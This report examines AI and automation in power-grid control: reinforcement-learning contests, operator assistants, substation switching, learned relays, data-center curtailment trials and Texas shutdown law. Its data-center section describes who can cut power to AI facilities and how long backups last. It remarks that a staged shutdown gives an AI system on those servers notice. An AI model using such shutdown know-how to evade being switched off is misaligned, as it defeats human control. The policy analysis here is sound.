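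The winning team used a method called double deep Q-learning. A neural network estimates *Q*, the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and training pushes its estimates toward

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ the situation that follows, and γ a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The program then takes the action with the highest estimate. Picking the maximum favors actions that the network happens to overrate, so the "double" version uses one network to pick the next action and another to value it. The team also gave its program a head start by first training it to imitate good decisions.

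A round in 2020 used a larger grid, with 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). One of that year's contests tested robustness by adding an opponent, a program that disconnects lines. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that practicing against an opponent produced more robust programs. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won by a comfortable margin, and Huawei came second. Neither company had much experience in the power sector. Their results speak well of their methods, but also suggest that the contest mainly tested skill at a simulated game and required little of the knowledge that control room operators have.

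Ranking programs by average score can also favor one that causes blackouts. A hypothetical program that scores 100 in 95 scenarios, but blacks out the grid and scores zero in five others, averages 95. It would beat a program that scores 90 every time and never causes a blackout, although no grid operator would accept the first program.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) says the field is still in its infancy and that researchers often tailor their methods to a particular competition. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) tested a program inspired by AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead through possible moves. The study used 1,004 scenarios of 28 days each, or about 77 simulated years, and held back a tenth for evaluation, but the grid was again the small one from 2019.

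| Grid | Lines | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| L2RPN in 2019, and the 2026 AlphaZero-style test | 20 | 5 |
| L2RPN round in 2020 | 59 | 22 |
| Model of the western North American grid | 11,006 | 3,526 |

The number of arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the grid, so success on a grid with 20 lines is weak evidence that a method will work on one with 11,000. Operators can make the problem easier by dividing a large grid into regions, but the best fix for an overload in one region may be in another.

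Inside the simulator, these programs act alone. GridOptions, the rerouting tool that operators already use, is only advisory.

### What is known about China

Chinese organizations took the top four places in both 2020 contests that the retrospective analysis covers. The State Grid Corporation of China, which runs most of the country's grid, and its North American research institute, GEIRI North America, finished behind Baidu and Huawei. State Grid therefore had people who could build such controllers, and it also ran control rooms where it could try them.

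*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype installed in State Grid's control center for Jiangsu, a coastal province north of Shanghai. The software exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. It used reinforcement learning to choose, in less than a second, actions that would keep voltages within limits and reduce the power lost in transmission.

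The Jiangsu prototype went further than a competition because it used data from a real provincial grid, but it controlled voltage and did not decide which plants should run. The reported results come from numerical studies on snapshots of the grid, so they do not show that the software's commands reached equipment without a person's approval. The prototype and the competition results make it plausible that a learned model could dispatch power plants in China, but they do not show that one is doing so. That would require documentation of which commands the model sends, which plants receive them, and who can stop them.

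### Assistants for control room operators

Language models address a different problem, which is that operators have too much to read. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in grid control in 2022, partly because of data overload and the mental strain on operators. Choi and colleagues report that operators have an average of eight monitors each, plus the large wall displays. They estimate that during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, transmission operators could receive more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one a second, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. Utilities have been asking software suppliers to solve the problem for over a decade, with little progress.

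Choi and colleagues propose an assistant called eGridGPT, which they are developing at the national laboratory where Kroposki works. It would handle a question from an operator in several steps:

1. A language model works out which of the control room's programs could answer the question.
2. It writes a short computer program that fetches the necessary files and runs a simulation.
3. It reads the result. If the simulation shows one failure leading to others, it writes another program to test remedies, such as changing plant outputs or switching a line.
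4. A digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the grid fed with live measurements, tests the proposed remedy.
5. The operator sees the recommendation, along with the reasons for it, and decides.

The fourth step is the main protection against a plausible but false answer. If the language model recommends a switching action that would overload a line, the digital twin should reveal the overload. But the twin relies on the same measurements as everything else in the control room. If a breaker is closed but the data show it as open, the twin will test the recommended action on a grid without the line it connects, and the bad advice may pass. Choi and colleagues stress that the quality of grid models and data varies, and that companies built them for people to use, not for training AI.

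The case studies do not report a trial in which operators using eGridGPT made faster or better decisions than operators without it. In one case study, language-model agents, one each for the utility, the market and the consumers, negotiated a plan to reduce customers' electricity use at peak times. The plan they agreed on kept consumption below the required level. This shows that the agents can reach an agreement, but it does not test them in an emergency with real alarms.

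Kroposki's yes-or-no alarm assistant belongs to the same project. In his example, it also warns that the grid may be heading for the first level of an energy emergency, gives the reason, and brings up the official procedure. Such a warning could save an operator several minutes of searching if it is correct, but wastes their attention if it is wrong.

The project's long-term aims go beyond advice. Kroposki lists "Automation especially in emergency condition" among the functions of a future control room. Operators have the least time in an emergency, which is a reason to automate, but it also means that nobody can check a recommendation carefully at the point when a learned model is likely to be least reliable.

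In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, was preparing to pilot Genie, a generative AI tool from the software company OATI. Engineers had been scanning hundreds of outage reports for keywords about maintenance, then entering the relevant items into software that calculates the effect on the grid. Genie would scan the reports and summarize the results in a report of its own. It would not switch any equipment, but if it missed a line outage, the engineers' calculations could treat that line as still in service.

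### Connection requests and research grants

Much of the news about AI on the grid concerns interconnection rather than dispatch or the control room. Interconnection is the process by which a new power plant or large customer gets permission to connect to the grid. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), PJM's chief strategy officer describes HyperQ, a tool PJM developed with Google's Tapestry project. HyperQ reviews application documents, including a developer's proof that it has the right to use a site, and points out possible gaps to PJM's staff. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and Duke Energy, a large US utility, are having success with AI in parts of this process. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine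 learning for interconnection planning.

These tools are in use or close to it, but they don't run the grid, and their mistakes have different consequences from dispatch errors. Missing a gap in an application can delay a project or let a weak one proceed, but staff have months to notice, whereas a wrong dispatch instruction can overload a line within minutes.

The Genesis Mission, the US government's program to apply AI to science and energy, covers both kinds of work. It had 297 projects across all fields in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes funding for tools that manage grid operations, speed up interconnection studies and support operators in real time. One of the grid awards went to a team led by Arizona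 State University, which will build a tool for planning scenarios, not for controlling the grid. The tool is meant to help prevent shortages and speed up decisions about new infrastructure, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026).

Grants show what the government wants built, and the grid projects were only months old in late 2026. Those that support operators in real time deserve the most attention because they could end up in the control room. After trying several uses, PJM (2024) concluded that AI had enormous potential that would take time to realize.

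### From NERC's advice to PJM's statement

In a 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, NERC advised companies to use the technology to support control room operators, who should remain responsible for decisions. The white paper is not a binding standard.

In December 2025, nine security agencies in seven countries issued more specific advice, also not legally binding. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers that run physical equipment in any industry, including power. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. It also warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information.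 The agencies suggest that buyers insist on being able to turn off AI features built into suppliers' products.

NERC's binding cybersecurity rules have had a more direct effect. Kroposki notes that they currently ban cloud services in this setting, so his team designed eGridGPT to run on a grid operator's own computers, or even a laptop. The ban keeps the most powerful commercial models out of the control room, because they run in their developers' data centers. The ban may not last, since Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that NERC is considering a fundamental change to these standards, largely because of the growing use of cloud services. An assistant in the cloud would be more capable, but the control room would then depend on a distant data center and its power supply.

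NERC released a roadmap for its cybersecurity standards in January 2026 (Georgoulis, *CIP Roadmap*). Attacks on AI tools ranked 18th in the survey of risks behind it, below the compromise of cloud systems (8th) and the manipulation of large loads (13th), according to Texas RE (2026), the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas. AI ranked low partly because the survey used historical precedent as one measure of likelihood, and few control rooms use AI tools, so there has been little opportunity for attacks on them.

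PJM stated its position on October 19, 2026, a few days after it hosted a conference on AI. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," Khan wrote, adding that the operator's discretion was more important than ever. Khan listed planning outages, improving forecasts, training operators and checking how well plants follow dispatch instructions as possible uses. PJM is not pursuing autonomous operation even though one of its board members, Le Xie, knows the research on learned control well. Xie gave the conference's keynote and co-wrote Su and colleagues' review of reinforcement learning.

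Khan's statement makes most sense as a promise about the decisions that control room operators make today, such as whether to override a dispatch result or call for emergency measures. Khan cannot have meant that a person approves every command, because automatic generation control already adjusts PJM's power plants every few seconds without human approval. The promise is a policy, and PJM could change it without changing any equipment.

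The security agencies recommend a firmer limit, encouraging companies to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An assistant connected this way can recommend opening a breaker, but a person has to carry out the command in a separate system. Kroposki's alarm assistant needs a connection into the control network because it carries out a redispatch once the operator answers yes. With that connection in place, a software change could let the assistant act without asking. If engineers had to build the connection first, the company and its regulator would have a much better chance of noticing.

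## Automatic switching in substations and local networks

PJM's promise not to pursue autonomous operation covers decisions in its control room. Substation equipment, however, has opened and closed breakers without human approval for decades, almost entirely by fixed rules.

### One fault from start to finish

Suppose an overhead line supplies 4,000 customers. Switches divide it into four sections of 1,000 customers each, and a normally open switch at the far end can connect it to a neighboring line. A branch falls on the second section. This sequence of events is typical, though the numbers are invented.

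The current jumps, and within about a tenth of a second the relay at the substation detects the fault and trips the breaker, cutting power to all 4,000 customers. Less than a second later the breaker closes again by itself, which engineers call automatic reclosing. This often works, because many faults on overhead lines are arcs through the air that stop once the voltage is gone. If the branch had dropped clear, customers would have noticed only a flicker. But it is still on the line, so the relay trips the breaker again. A second reclosing attempt some seconds later also fails, and the breaker stays open.

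Software now locates the damage using sensors along the line, which record whether the fault current passed them. The sensor between the first and second sections recorded it and the next one did not, so the damage must be in the second section. The software opens the switches on both sides of that section. It then closes the substation breaker to restore the first section, and the switch at the far end to feed the third and fourth sections from the neighboring line. Within minutes 3,000 customers have power again, and the other 1,000 wait for a repair crew.

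The software has to check that the neighboring line has spare capacity before it closes the far switch. If that line has a limit of 10 MW and already carries 6 MW, picking up both sections, at 2.5 MW each, would bring it to 11 MW, so the software restores only one.

Many local networks cannot fully automate switching because their switches have no motor or communication link. According to *Développement d’un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report by France's energy regulator, CRE, distribution companies weigh the cost of a remotely controlled switch against the likelihood of faults and the number of customers. None of the companies it compares had installed these switches in more than 14% of the small substations that supply household voltage. A technician has to visit the others to operate the switches.

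### How people left the loop

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Monitoring, control and operation of the EDF distribution network* (1993) describes how EDF, then France's national electricity company, automated some of the switching that staff used to do by hand. EDF's first substations generally had staff on site, and only the initial disconnection was automatic. Staff found that a line often stayed on when they switched it back on, so engineers added automatic reclosing. Staff then found that switching on by hand sometimes worked even after automatic reclosing had failed, so engineers added a device that briefly grounds the faulty conductor at the substation so that the arc can go out before the line's breaker has to open. Calmet's *Service Resumption Automata* (2009) explains that controllers linked to the protection system also restore service automatically on transmission networks.

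EDF's engineers turned what the staff had learned into fixed rules, which are easy to test. A technician can disconnect a relay from the line, feed it a known current and time its response. A relay set to 1,200 amperes (A) must trip at 1,300 A but not at 1,100 A.

### Three ways to open a breaker

A high-voltage breaker stores the energy it needs to open, often in a charged spring. A latch holds the spring, and a small electromagnet called the trip coil releases it. The substation's batteries power the coil, so the breaker can open even during a blackout.

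A control room operator opens the breaker by selecting it on a screen and confirming the command. The energy management system sends the command to a computer in the substation, which energizes the coil. Someone inside the substation can do the same from a panel. A selector there usually has a "local" position that blocks commands from the control center, although relays can still trip the breaker.

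The third way is a button or lever on the breaker itself that releases the latch mechanically. It needs no battery, network or computer, and utilities have fallen back on manual switching after cyberattacks. But someone has to travel to the site and stand next to high-voltage equipment.

An open breaker can close again on command, so a crew keeps a line dead by also opening a disconnector (a switch with a visible gap) and locking it open.

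In an older substation, separate copper wires carry each signal between the relay, the panel and the breaker. A digital substation digitizes measurements near the equipment and sends them, along with trip commands, over a shared fiber-optic network. It also combines more functions in fewer devices. In a specification from RTE (2022), the French operator behind the rerouting competitions, one type of substation controller commands the breaker, locates faults and restores service.

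Digital substations make remote switching easier and let engineers inspect and adjust more from a distance. The biggest change is to the control panel in the substation, which is often a screen whose commands pass through the same network and software as remote commands, so one failure can disable both. Utilities can send every message over two separate networks, which protects against a cut cable but not against a software error that both networks share. The mechanical release works as before if the manufacturer still fits one and staff know how to use it.

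### Where AI is already at work

The AI tools in daily use on local networks mostly look for damage. CRE lists several at Enedis, the company that runs most of France's distribution network:

- CARTOLINE BT analyzes smart-meter data to detect probable failures on low-voltage lines before customers lose power.
- CARTOLINE HTA estimates where faults lie on medium-voltage overhead lines, and all 25 of Enedis's regional offices have it.
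- DORA looks for defects in photographs of overhead lines.
- RAPTOR picks out the medium-voltage lines most in need of replacement, and regional staff have used it since 2024.

People use these tools to decide where to look or what to replace, and none of the tools opens a breaker. A false alarm wastes a crew's time. A missed defect may lead to a fault, but an ordinary relay will still disconnect the line. CRE reports good experience in the field with CARTOLINE BT but gives no error rates for any of the four tools. It also finds relatively few mature uses of AI on the networks, partly because companies first have to extract and clean their data.

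### RTE's zone controllers

RTE has gone further and lets software manage power flow in small areas of its grid. Wind and solar farms in the countryside sometimes produce more than the local 63 kV and 90 kV lines can carry. Building lines for a few windy hours a year is expensive, so RTE occasionally cuts the farms' output instead and pays for the loss. Controllers called NAZA, a French abbreviation for "new adaptive zone controllers", make these cuts across a whole zone (RTE, 2025).

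Parisot's *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (2025) describes closed-loop control of about ten substations at a time. The controllers act within seconds. The control center plans further ahead, and substation protection remains the last resort, acting within milliseconds.

The method is model predictive control, in which the software carries out only the first step of its plan, measures the result and plans again. Straub, Olaru and colleagues (2018), in *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment*, worked out a version with RTE. It predicts the flow *F* on each line from

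$$F = F^0 + \sum_n k_n\,\Delta P_n$$

where *F*⁰ is the measured flow, Δ*P*ₙ is the change in power fed in at place *n*, and *k*ₙ is the share of that change that reaches the line.

Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 112 MW after another line fails. If 80% of a wind farm's output flows over the line, the farm has to produce 12 / 0.8 = 15 MW less. If the share were 30%, it would have to produce 40 MW less. Straub and colleagues report that the rules in use at the time required cutting all or half of the output, which would have meant a reduction of at least 30 MW for a 60 MW farm.

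The software also has little time to act. In an example from Straub and colleagues, a line can tolerate an overload of 15 MW for one minute before it disconnects automatically. A wind farm takes about 45 seconds to respond to an order, which leaves 15 seconds to decide. The software recalculates every two seconds. Batteries respond in about one second, so they can absorb the surplus while the wind farms reduce their output.

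None of this uses machine learning. The *k* values follow from the grid's equations, and an engineer can recalculate them, whereas BCOOLER learned its predictions from data. Straub and colleagues tested their design only in simulation, on a zone with 22 lines, but Parisot confirms in slides that NAZA uses model predictive control. *Nonlinearity handling in MPC for Power Congestion management in sub-transmission areas* presents a later design that adds yes-or-no decisions and still relies on conventional optimization.

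RTE (2026) counts 8 of these controllers in service at the end of 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024, while CRE puts the 2024 figure at 15. CRE has set targets for another 50 between 2025 and 2028.

There is less evidence that the controllers help. The share of renewable output lost to grid limits rose from 0.08–0.16% in 2022 to 0.52–0.66% in 2024, above the national goal of 0.3%. More farms connected in those years and RTE deliberately built less grid for them, so the rise does not show that the controllers failed. CRE reports that this policy of building less made room for 18 GW of new capacity and avoided about €1.8 billion of investment between 2021 and 2024, at a cost of about €15 million a year in lost output. With at most 18 controllers running, most of the saving probably comes from the policy. A fair test would compare the energy lost in a NAZA zone with what the old rules would have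 cut in the same hours, but neither RTE nor CRE reports one.

The controllers also need installations that can respond to their orders. Small-scale solar capacity on Enedis's low-voltage network grew from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024, but most of these installations lack the equipment to receive an order. CRE warns that in some places the farms that can respond are no longer enough to relieve the lines. Separate controllers can also work against each other. In its *Orientations stratégiques de la R&D 2025-2028* (2025), RTE warns that uncoordinated local actions could add to costs, and it plans a system to coordinate them by about 2030.

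RTE and CRE describe NAZA as cutting back wind and solar output, not opening breakers. *Scalable Iterative Algorithm for Solving Optimal Transmission Switching with De-energization* (2025) reports that grid operators often spend considerable time working out by hand which breakers should be open. Some of RTE's lines run above roads or buildings, where a line that overheats and sags is dangerous, so the best switching pattern after a failure may deliberately leave a small area without power.

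Some vendors offer AI and switching in one product. GE Vernova, which makes grid equipment, lists "AI algorithms" in the software of its GridBeats ZAC controller, along with fault isolation, service restoration and fast disconnection of customers. The company does not say which of these functions the AI performs, so buyers should ask that first.

| System | Learned model? | What it can operate |
|---|---|---|
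| Conventional relay with automatic reclosing | No | Breakers, without approval |
| Conventional restoration software | No | Breakers and line switches |
| RTE's NAZA | No | Wind and solar output |
| Enedis's CARTOLINE, DORA and RAPTOR | AI, according to CRE | Nothing |
| GE Vernova's GridBeats ZAC | AI, according to the vendor | Switches and customer load; the AI's part is unclear |
| Experimental learned relays | Yes | Simulated breakers |

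### The dispute over learned relays

Researchers have proposed using learned models to decide whether a fault exists, as relays do now. Protection engineers are reluctant because a relay can fail in two ways, and reducing the risk of one usually raises the risk of the other. If it misses a fault, the current keeps damaging equipment until relays farther away disconnect a larger area. If it trips without a fault, it disconnects a healthy line, perhaps when neighboring lines are already fully loaded.

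Training data are also scarce because any one line has few faults, so developers mostly train on simulated ones. Engineers cannot test a learned detector as thoroughly as a 1,200 A setting. One detector in a recent study bases each decision on 6,144 measured values, which have far too many possible combinations to test them all.

*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test so far. The researchers trained three detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV line. Every 2.5 milliseconds, each detector used the latest 20 milliseconds of voltage and current from eight places to decide whether there was a fault. The researchers adjusted all three so that, when there was no fault, about one in 1,000 decisions was a false alarm.

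All three detectors scored above 0.999 on the usual measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. But once a fault had developed, the best detector, built from decision trees, missed it in 0.007% of its decisions, while the worst, a simple linear model, missed it in 1.99%, about 280 times as often. A score of 0.999 is therefore weak evidence that a detector is fit to trip a breaker.

Even the best one had trouble just after a fault ended, when traces of the disturbance remain on the line. It gave at least one false alarm at that stage in 11.3% of the simulations. On a real line this is when reclosing should restore power, and a false trip would defeat it. Oelhaf and colleagues also made the detector more cautious:

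| False alarms allowed | Decisions that missed a developed fault | Simulations with a false alarm after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007% | 11.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.195% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.575% | 0.2% |

The false alarms nearly disappear, but the detector misses faults more than 200 times as often. A relay could instead wait for several alarms in a row, which would slow its response.

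The simulations are also too short to show how often a detector would give false alarms in service. Each lasts one second, so all 9,022 come to about two and a half hours. The best detector gave a false alarm before the fault began in 0.011% of them, or about one simulation. That rate would mean nearly ten false alarms a day on a working line. One event is too few for a reliable estimate, but even a detector with no false alarms in that time could average one an hour. Relays have to run for years without a false alarm. The data also leave out harmless disturbances that a relay must ignore, such as the surge when a transformer is switched on.

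Supporters of learned relays reply that the old settings are becoming less reliable too. A conventional generator can push several times its normal current into a short circuit. The inverters that connect solar farms, batteries and many wind farms limit their current to little more than normal, to protect their electronics. On a line that normally carries up to 800 A, a fault might draw 5,000 A from a conventional plant, and a relay set to trip at 1,500 A can easily distinguish the two. If a solar farm that can supply at most 1,000 A replaces the plant, the relay never trips. Lowering the setting to 900 A would catch the fault, but the relay could then also trip when high demand slightly overloads the line. RTE expects the spread of power electronics to eventually undermine existing protection schemes.

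The 2026 test gives this reply some support. The best detector did almost as well on the fifth of faults with the weakest current, where it missed 0.008% of decisions, as on the strongest fifth, where it missed 0.006%. But Oelhaf and colleagues did not test faults fed by inverters separately, and they conclude that their results do not show that the detectors are ready for use. The test also does not show that the detectors outperform a complete relay. The conventional rule in the comparison missed 38% of decisions, but it was deliberately limited to responding to imbalance between the three phases of the current. It therefore detects almost none of the faults that affect all three phases equally, which a complete relay detects by other means.

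Its median delay was also about 9 milliseconds longer than the best detector's. The detector's advantage is small compared with the few cycles a breaker needs to open, and the figures exclude the detector's computing time.

*A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) describes still weaker results from relays trained by reinforcement learning on a small simulated network. They missed 0.38% of faults and failed to coordinate in 1.28% of cases. Relays have to coordinate so that the one nearest the fault trips first and healthy lines stay in service.

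Inverters are a good reason to replace old settings, but the replacement doesn't have to be a learned model. A differential relay, for example, compares the current entering a line with the current leaving it and trips if they don't match. It needs a reliable communication link between the two ends, but it depends much less on a large fault current and follows a rule that a technician can test.

Utilities could also add a learned detector to a conventional relay. If either can trip the breaker, the pair will catch more faults but will also produce the false trips of both. If the breaker trips only when both detect a fault, false trips become rarer, but the detector can block a needed trip. Leaving the detector disconnected from the trip coil for a few years and comparing its decisions with the relay's would be safer. The utility would then have a record of how the detector behaves through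 thousands of hours of normal operation, which the simulations cannot provide.

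## Turning a data center down or off from the grid side

A grid operator that runs short of power can ask a data center to use less, which is called curtailment, or have the utility open a breaker and disconnect the site. During curtailment, the site stays connected to the grid, and its staff and software choose which servers to slow down. Disconnection cuts off all grid power and doesn't require the staff's agreement. The servers may still run at full speed on batteries and generators, so disconnection can affect the computing less than curtailment does.

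### Slowing jobs down on request

Emerald AI, a company in which NVIDIA and the British network company National Grid have invested, makes software for curtailment called Emerald Conductor. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, describe how it works:

1. Conductor receives actual and forecast demand on the local grid, which shows when a peak is coming.
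2. Each computing job carries a label for the slowdown its user will tolerate. A Flex 0 job must not slow down at all. Flex 1, 2 and 3 jobs may lose up to 10%, 25% and 50% of their average speed over three to six hours.
3. A simulator predicts how much power each possible measure would save and how much it would slow each job.
4. Conductor chooses the measures and sends commands to a program on each node, a group of eight chips.

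Conductor can cap the chips' power, which lowers their voltage and clock speed. It can also give a job fewer chips or pause it, letting a training job save its progress first.

In one mix of jobs from the company's first field trial, Flex 0 jobs used 14 of the cluster's 32 nodes, a Flex 2 job used 4, and two Flex 3 training jobs used 8 and 6. If every node draws the same power, a 25% cut equals the power drawn by 8 nodes. Conductor's "greedy" rule starts with the most flexible jobs, so it could pause the 8-node training job and leave the others alone. The real saving would fall slightly short because idle chips still draw a little power. Pausing the training job for three hours in a six-hour period halves its output, which is the most allowed for that job.

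The "fair" rule spreads the slowdown over all the flexible jobs. If power fell only in proportion to speed, slowing each job as much as its limit allows would save 14 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 8 nodes' worth of power, just enough to meet the target. In practice there is some slack, because capping a chip's power often reduces its speed by a smaller proportion. A data center that mainly answers live chatbot requests could cut much less power, because Conductor doesn't reduce power to those jobs.

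Conductor combines a trained model with selection rules that engineers wrote, and on the four-level scale of authority it acts alone.

### The trials in Phoenix and London

The first trial used 256 NVIDIA chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Two local utilities required the cluster to cut its power by 25% for three hours during peak demand, ramp down and up over 15 minutes, and stay below its earlier level afterwards instead of catching up on delayed work. Colangelo and colleagues report that it did so on May 1 and May 3, 2025. In another test, they re-enacted a California emergency from August 2020, and the cluster cut its power by 15% and then by a further 10%. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, Conductor delivered every reduction, and no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

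Most of the paper's authors work for Emerald AI, and the others work for NVIDIA, EPRI and one of the utilities. The trial was also small. The chips are rated at about 400 W each, so the cluster's chips draw around 102 kW in total, and a quarter of that is 26 kW. That would supply six or seven homes at peak, by ERCOT's rule of thumb of 250 homes per megawatt. The team measured only the chips' power, not the power used by cooling and the rest of the building. It had also profiled every job beforehand, which a cloud company with thousands of unfamiliar jobs could not do.

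A British trial tested faster and longer responses. According to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology Successfully Demonstrates the Ability of Data*, Conductor managed 96 newer NVIDIA chips at a London data center over five days in December 2025. The partners sent it more than 200 simulated grid events, including the half-time surge in demand during football matches. The cluster reduced its power by up to 40% and sustained some reductions for up to 10 hours. In one test it shed 30% of its load in about 30 seconds. That is too slow to stop the first fall in frequency after a power plant fails, but it would help soon afterwards.

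Neither trial covered a whole data center. National Grid describes the London trial as the blueprint for Aurora, an NVIDIA site in Virginia. Aurora is nearly 100 MW, about a thousand times the power of the chips in the Phoenix trial. Results from a site that size would be much more informative.

In both trials, the facility's own software carried out the reduction. In this arrangement, the utility sends a signal and reads its meter but does not directly control the reduction. If the software failed or someone tampered with it, the meter would show that demand had not fallen, and the utility's remaining option would be to open a breaker.

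### Who can open which breaker

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call the organization that can physically carry out a shutdown the "intervention owner". It may not be the company that developed or owns the AI. A data center has several intervention owners.

| Who | What they can switch | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Breakers in the substation and on the line, from its control room or on site | Everything that the batteries and generators can supply |
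| Grid operator | Usually nothing directly; it instructs the utility | The same |
| Facility staff | The main switchgear, generators, battery systems and feeds to the racks | Whatever they leave on, plus any batteries inside the racks |
| Company running the servers, if it rents the space | Its own servers and jobs | Other tenants' equipment |

The utility can act without the facility's cooperation, but it can cut off only one of the site's power sources. Facility staff can cut off all of them and can also shut down a single rack, whereas the utility's breaker cuts off every customer in the building.

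### How long the backup lasts

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the main kinds of backup. In a centralized design, each battery system supports 2 to 5 MW of load. In a decentralized one, small units of 3 to 4 kW sit in the racks, so a 100 MW site would need at least 25,000 of them. Opening a breaker upstream of the racks does not stop these units, but they run only briefly because both designs are meant to cover a short disturbance or the time it takes to start a generator.

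Other sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries. The flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine, which then takes over.

After that, the limit is fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site would use about 27,000 liters an hour, or nearly a full road tanker. A site that stored a day's fuel could run for a day after the utility opened its breaker, and longer if tankers kept arriving. Authorities could block the deliveries, but the servers would still have many hours of power. A site with its own gas-fired power plant might not need deliveries.

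Grid accidents have repeatedly tested this. In Virginia, where data centers are unusually concentrated, large numbers of them have lost grid power or disconnected from it and kept running on backup power.

### When 1,500 MW left at once

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. Relays correctly cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. Automatic reclosing then tried to restore the line three times from each end, but the fault was permanent, so the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby briefly fell to 25% to 40% of normal.

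Many data centers have controls that count such dips. A typical scheme moves the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load immediately left the grid for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centers. NERC found that none of the utility's equipment had disconnected them. The reclosing and the counting were both fixed automation with reasonable rules, but engineers had not allowed for their combined effect.

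The sudden drop in demand left the grid with too much generation. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines. To lower it, operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which support the voltage. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous, but warned that the risk would grow with the size of such events.

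A larger transfer followed on July 22, 2026. Wharton (2026) reports in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power after a fault on another 230 kV line in Virginia, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. According to PJM, data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, and the resulting high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Together, these figures slightly exceed the fall in PJM's total load, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM reduced the output of power plants and was back within its balancing limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 allowed by the applicable standard.

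The second wave shows a risk of planned mass shutdowns, which is that disconnecting some sites can push others off the grid too. On a smaller grid, frequency would be a bigger problem. If the 60 GW grid from the earlier example lost 3,800 MW of demand, its frequency would start rising at about 0.48 Hz per second and, without any response, would reach 60.5 Hz in about a second. Generators that disconnect at that level could then remove too much supply and leave the grid short of power.

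Most of this harm to the grid comes from losing the load suddenly. An operator that disconnected 3,800 MW in blocks over 15 minutes would remove about 250 MW a minute and could reduce generation to match. Load should also return gradually, and NERC recommends that grid operators agree with large customers in advance on how fast. The drawback of a staged shutdown is that it gives anyone using the last servers, or any AI system running on them, 15 minutes' notice.

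### What Texas law requires

Texas has gone furthest in writing data center shutdowns into law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in 2025, contains several powers that apply to different customers.

| Power | Which customers | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup or curtailment | Sites requesting a new or expanded connection for a total load above 75 MW, with backup for at least half their demand | In a shortage, after ERCOT has used all available market services except those that respond to frequency | ERCOT can have the utility require the site to run its backup or use less |
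| Mandatory curtailment | Customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025 | During firm load shed | The utility curtails the load under a protocol agreed beforehand |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 MW that do not already respond to wholesale prices | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The site stays curtailed until the emergency ends or it can safely return |
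| Conditions on sharing a site | New large loads beside an existing power plant | During events that the state's utility commission specifies | The commission can require the customer to reduce its load |

Firm load shed is the last-resort disconnection of customers who normally have a right to uninterrupted power. The requirement to accept it has no 75 MW threshold, although summaries of the law often apply that threshold to every provision. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's analysis, gives the same interpretation. Certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities are exempt from the requirement. The commission can lower the 75 MW threshold for the connection standards.

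Senate Bill 6 requires utilities to have a protocol for curtailing each covered customer and to install "any necessary equipment or technology" before the customer connects. Utilities must also confer with the customer, where feasible, to coordinate the curtailment. The law does not specifically require a breaker that ERCOT can open remotely. Such a breaker would meet the equipment requirement, but a signal to the customer's own software might too, if it worked. Under the backup-or-curtailment provision, ERCOT orders the utility to act and the utility then orders the customer, although Utility Dive describes the law as giving ERCOT authority to disconnect data centers.

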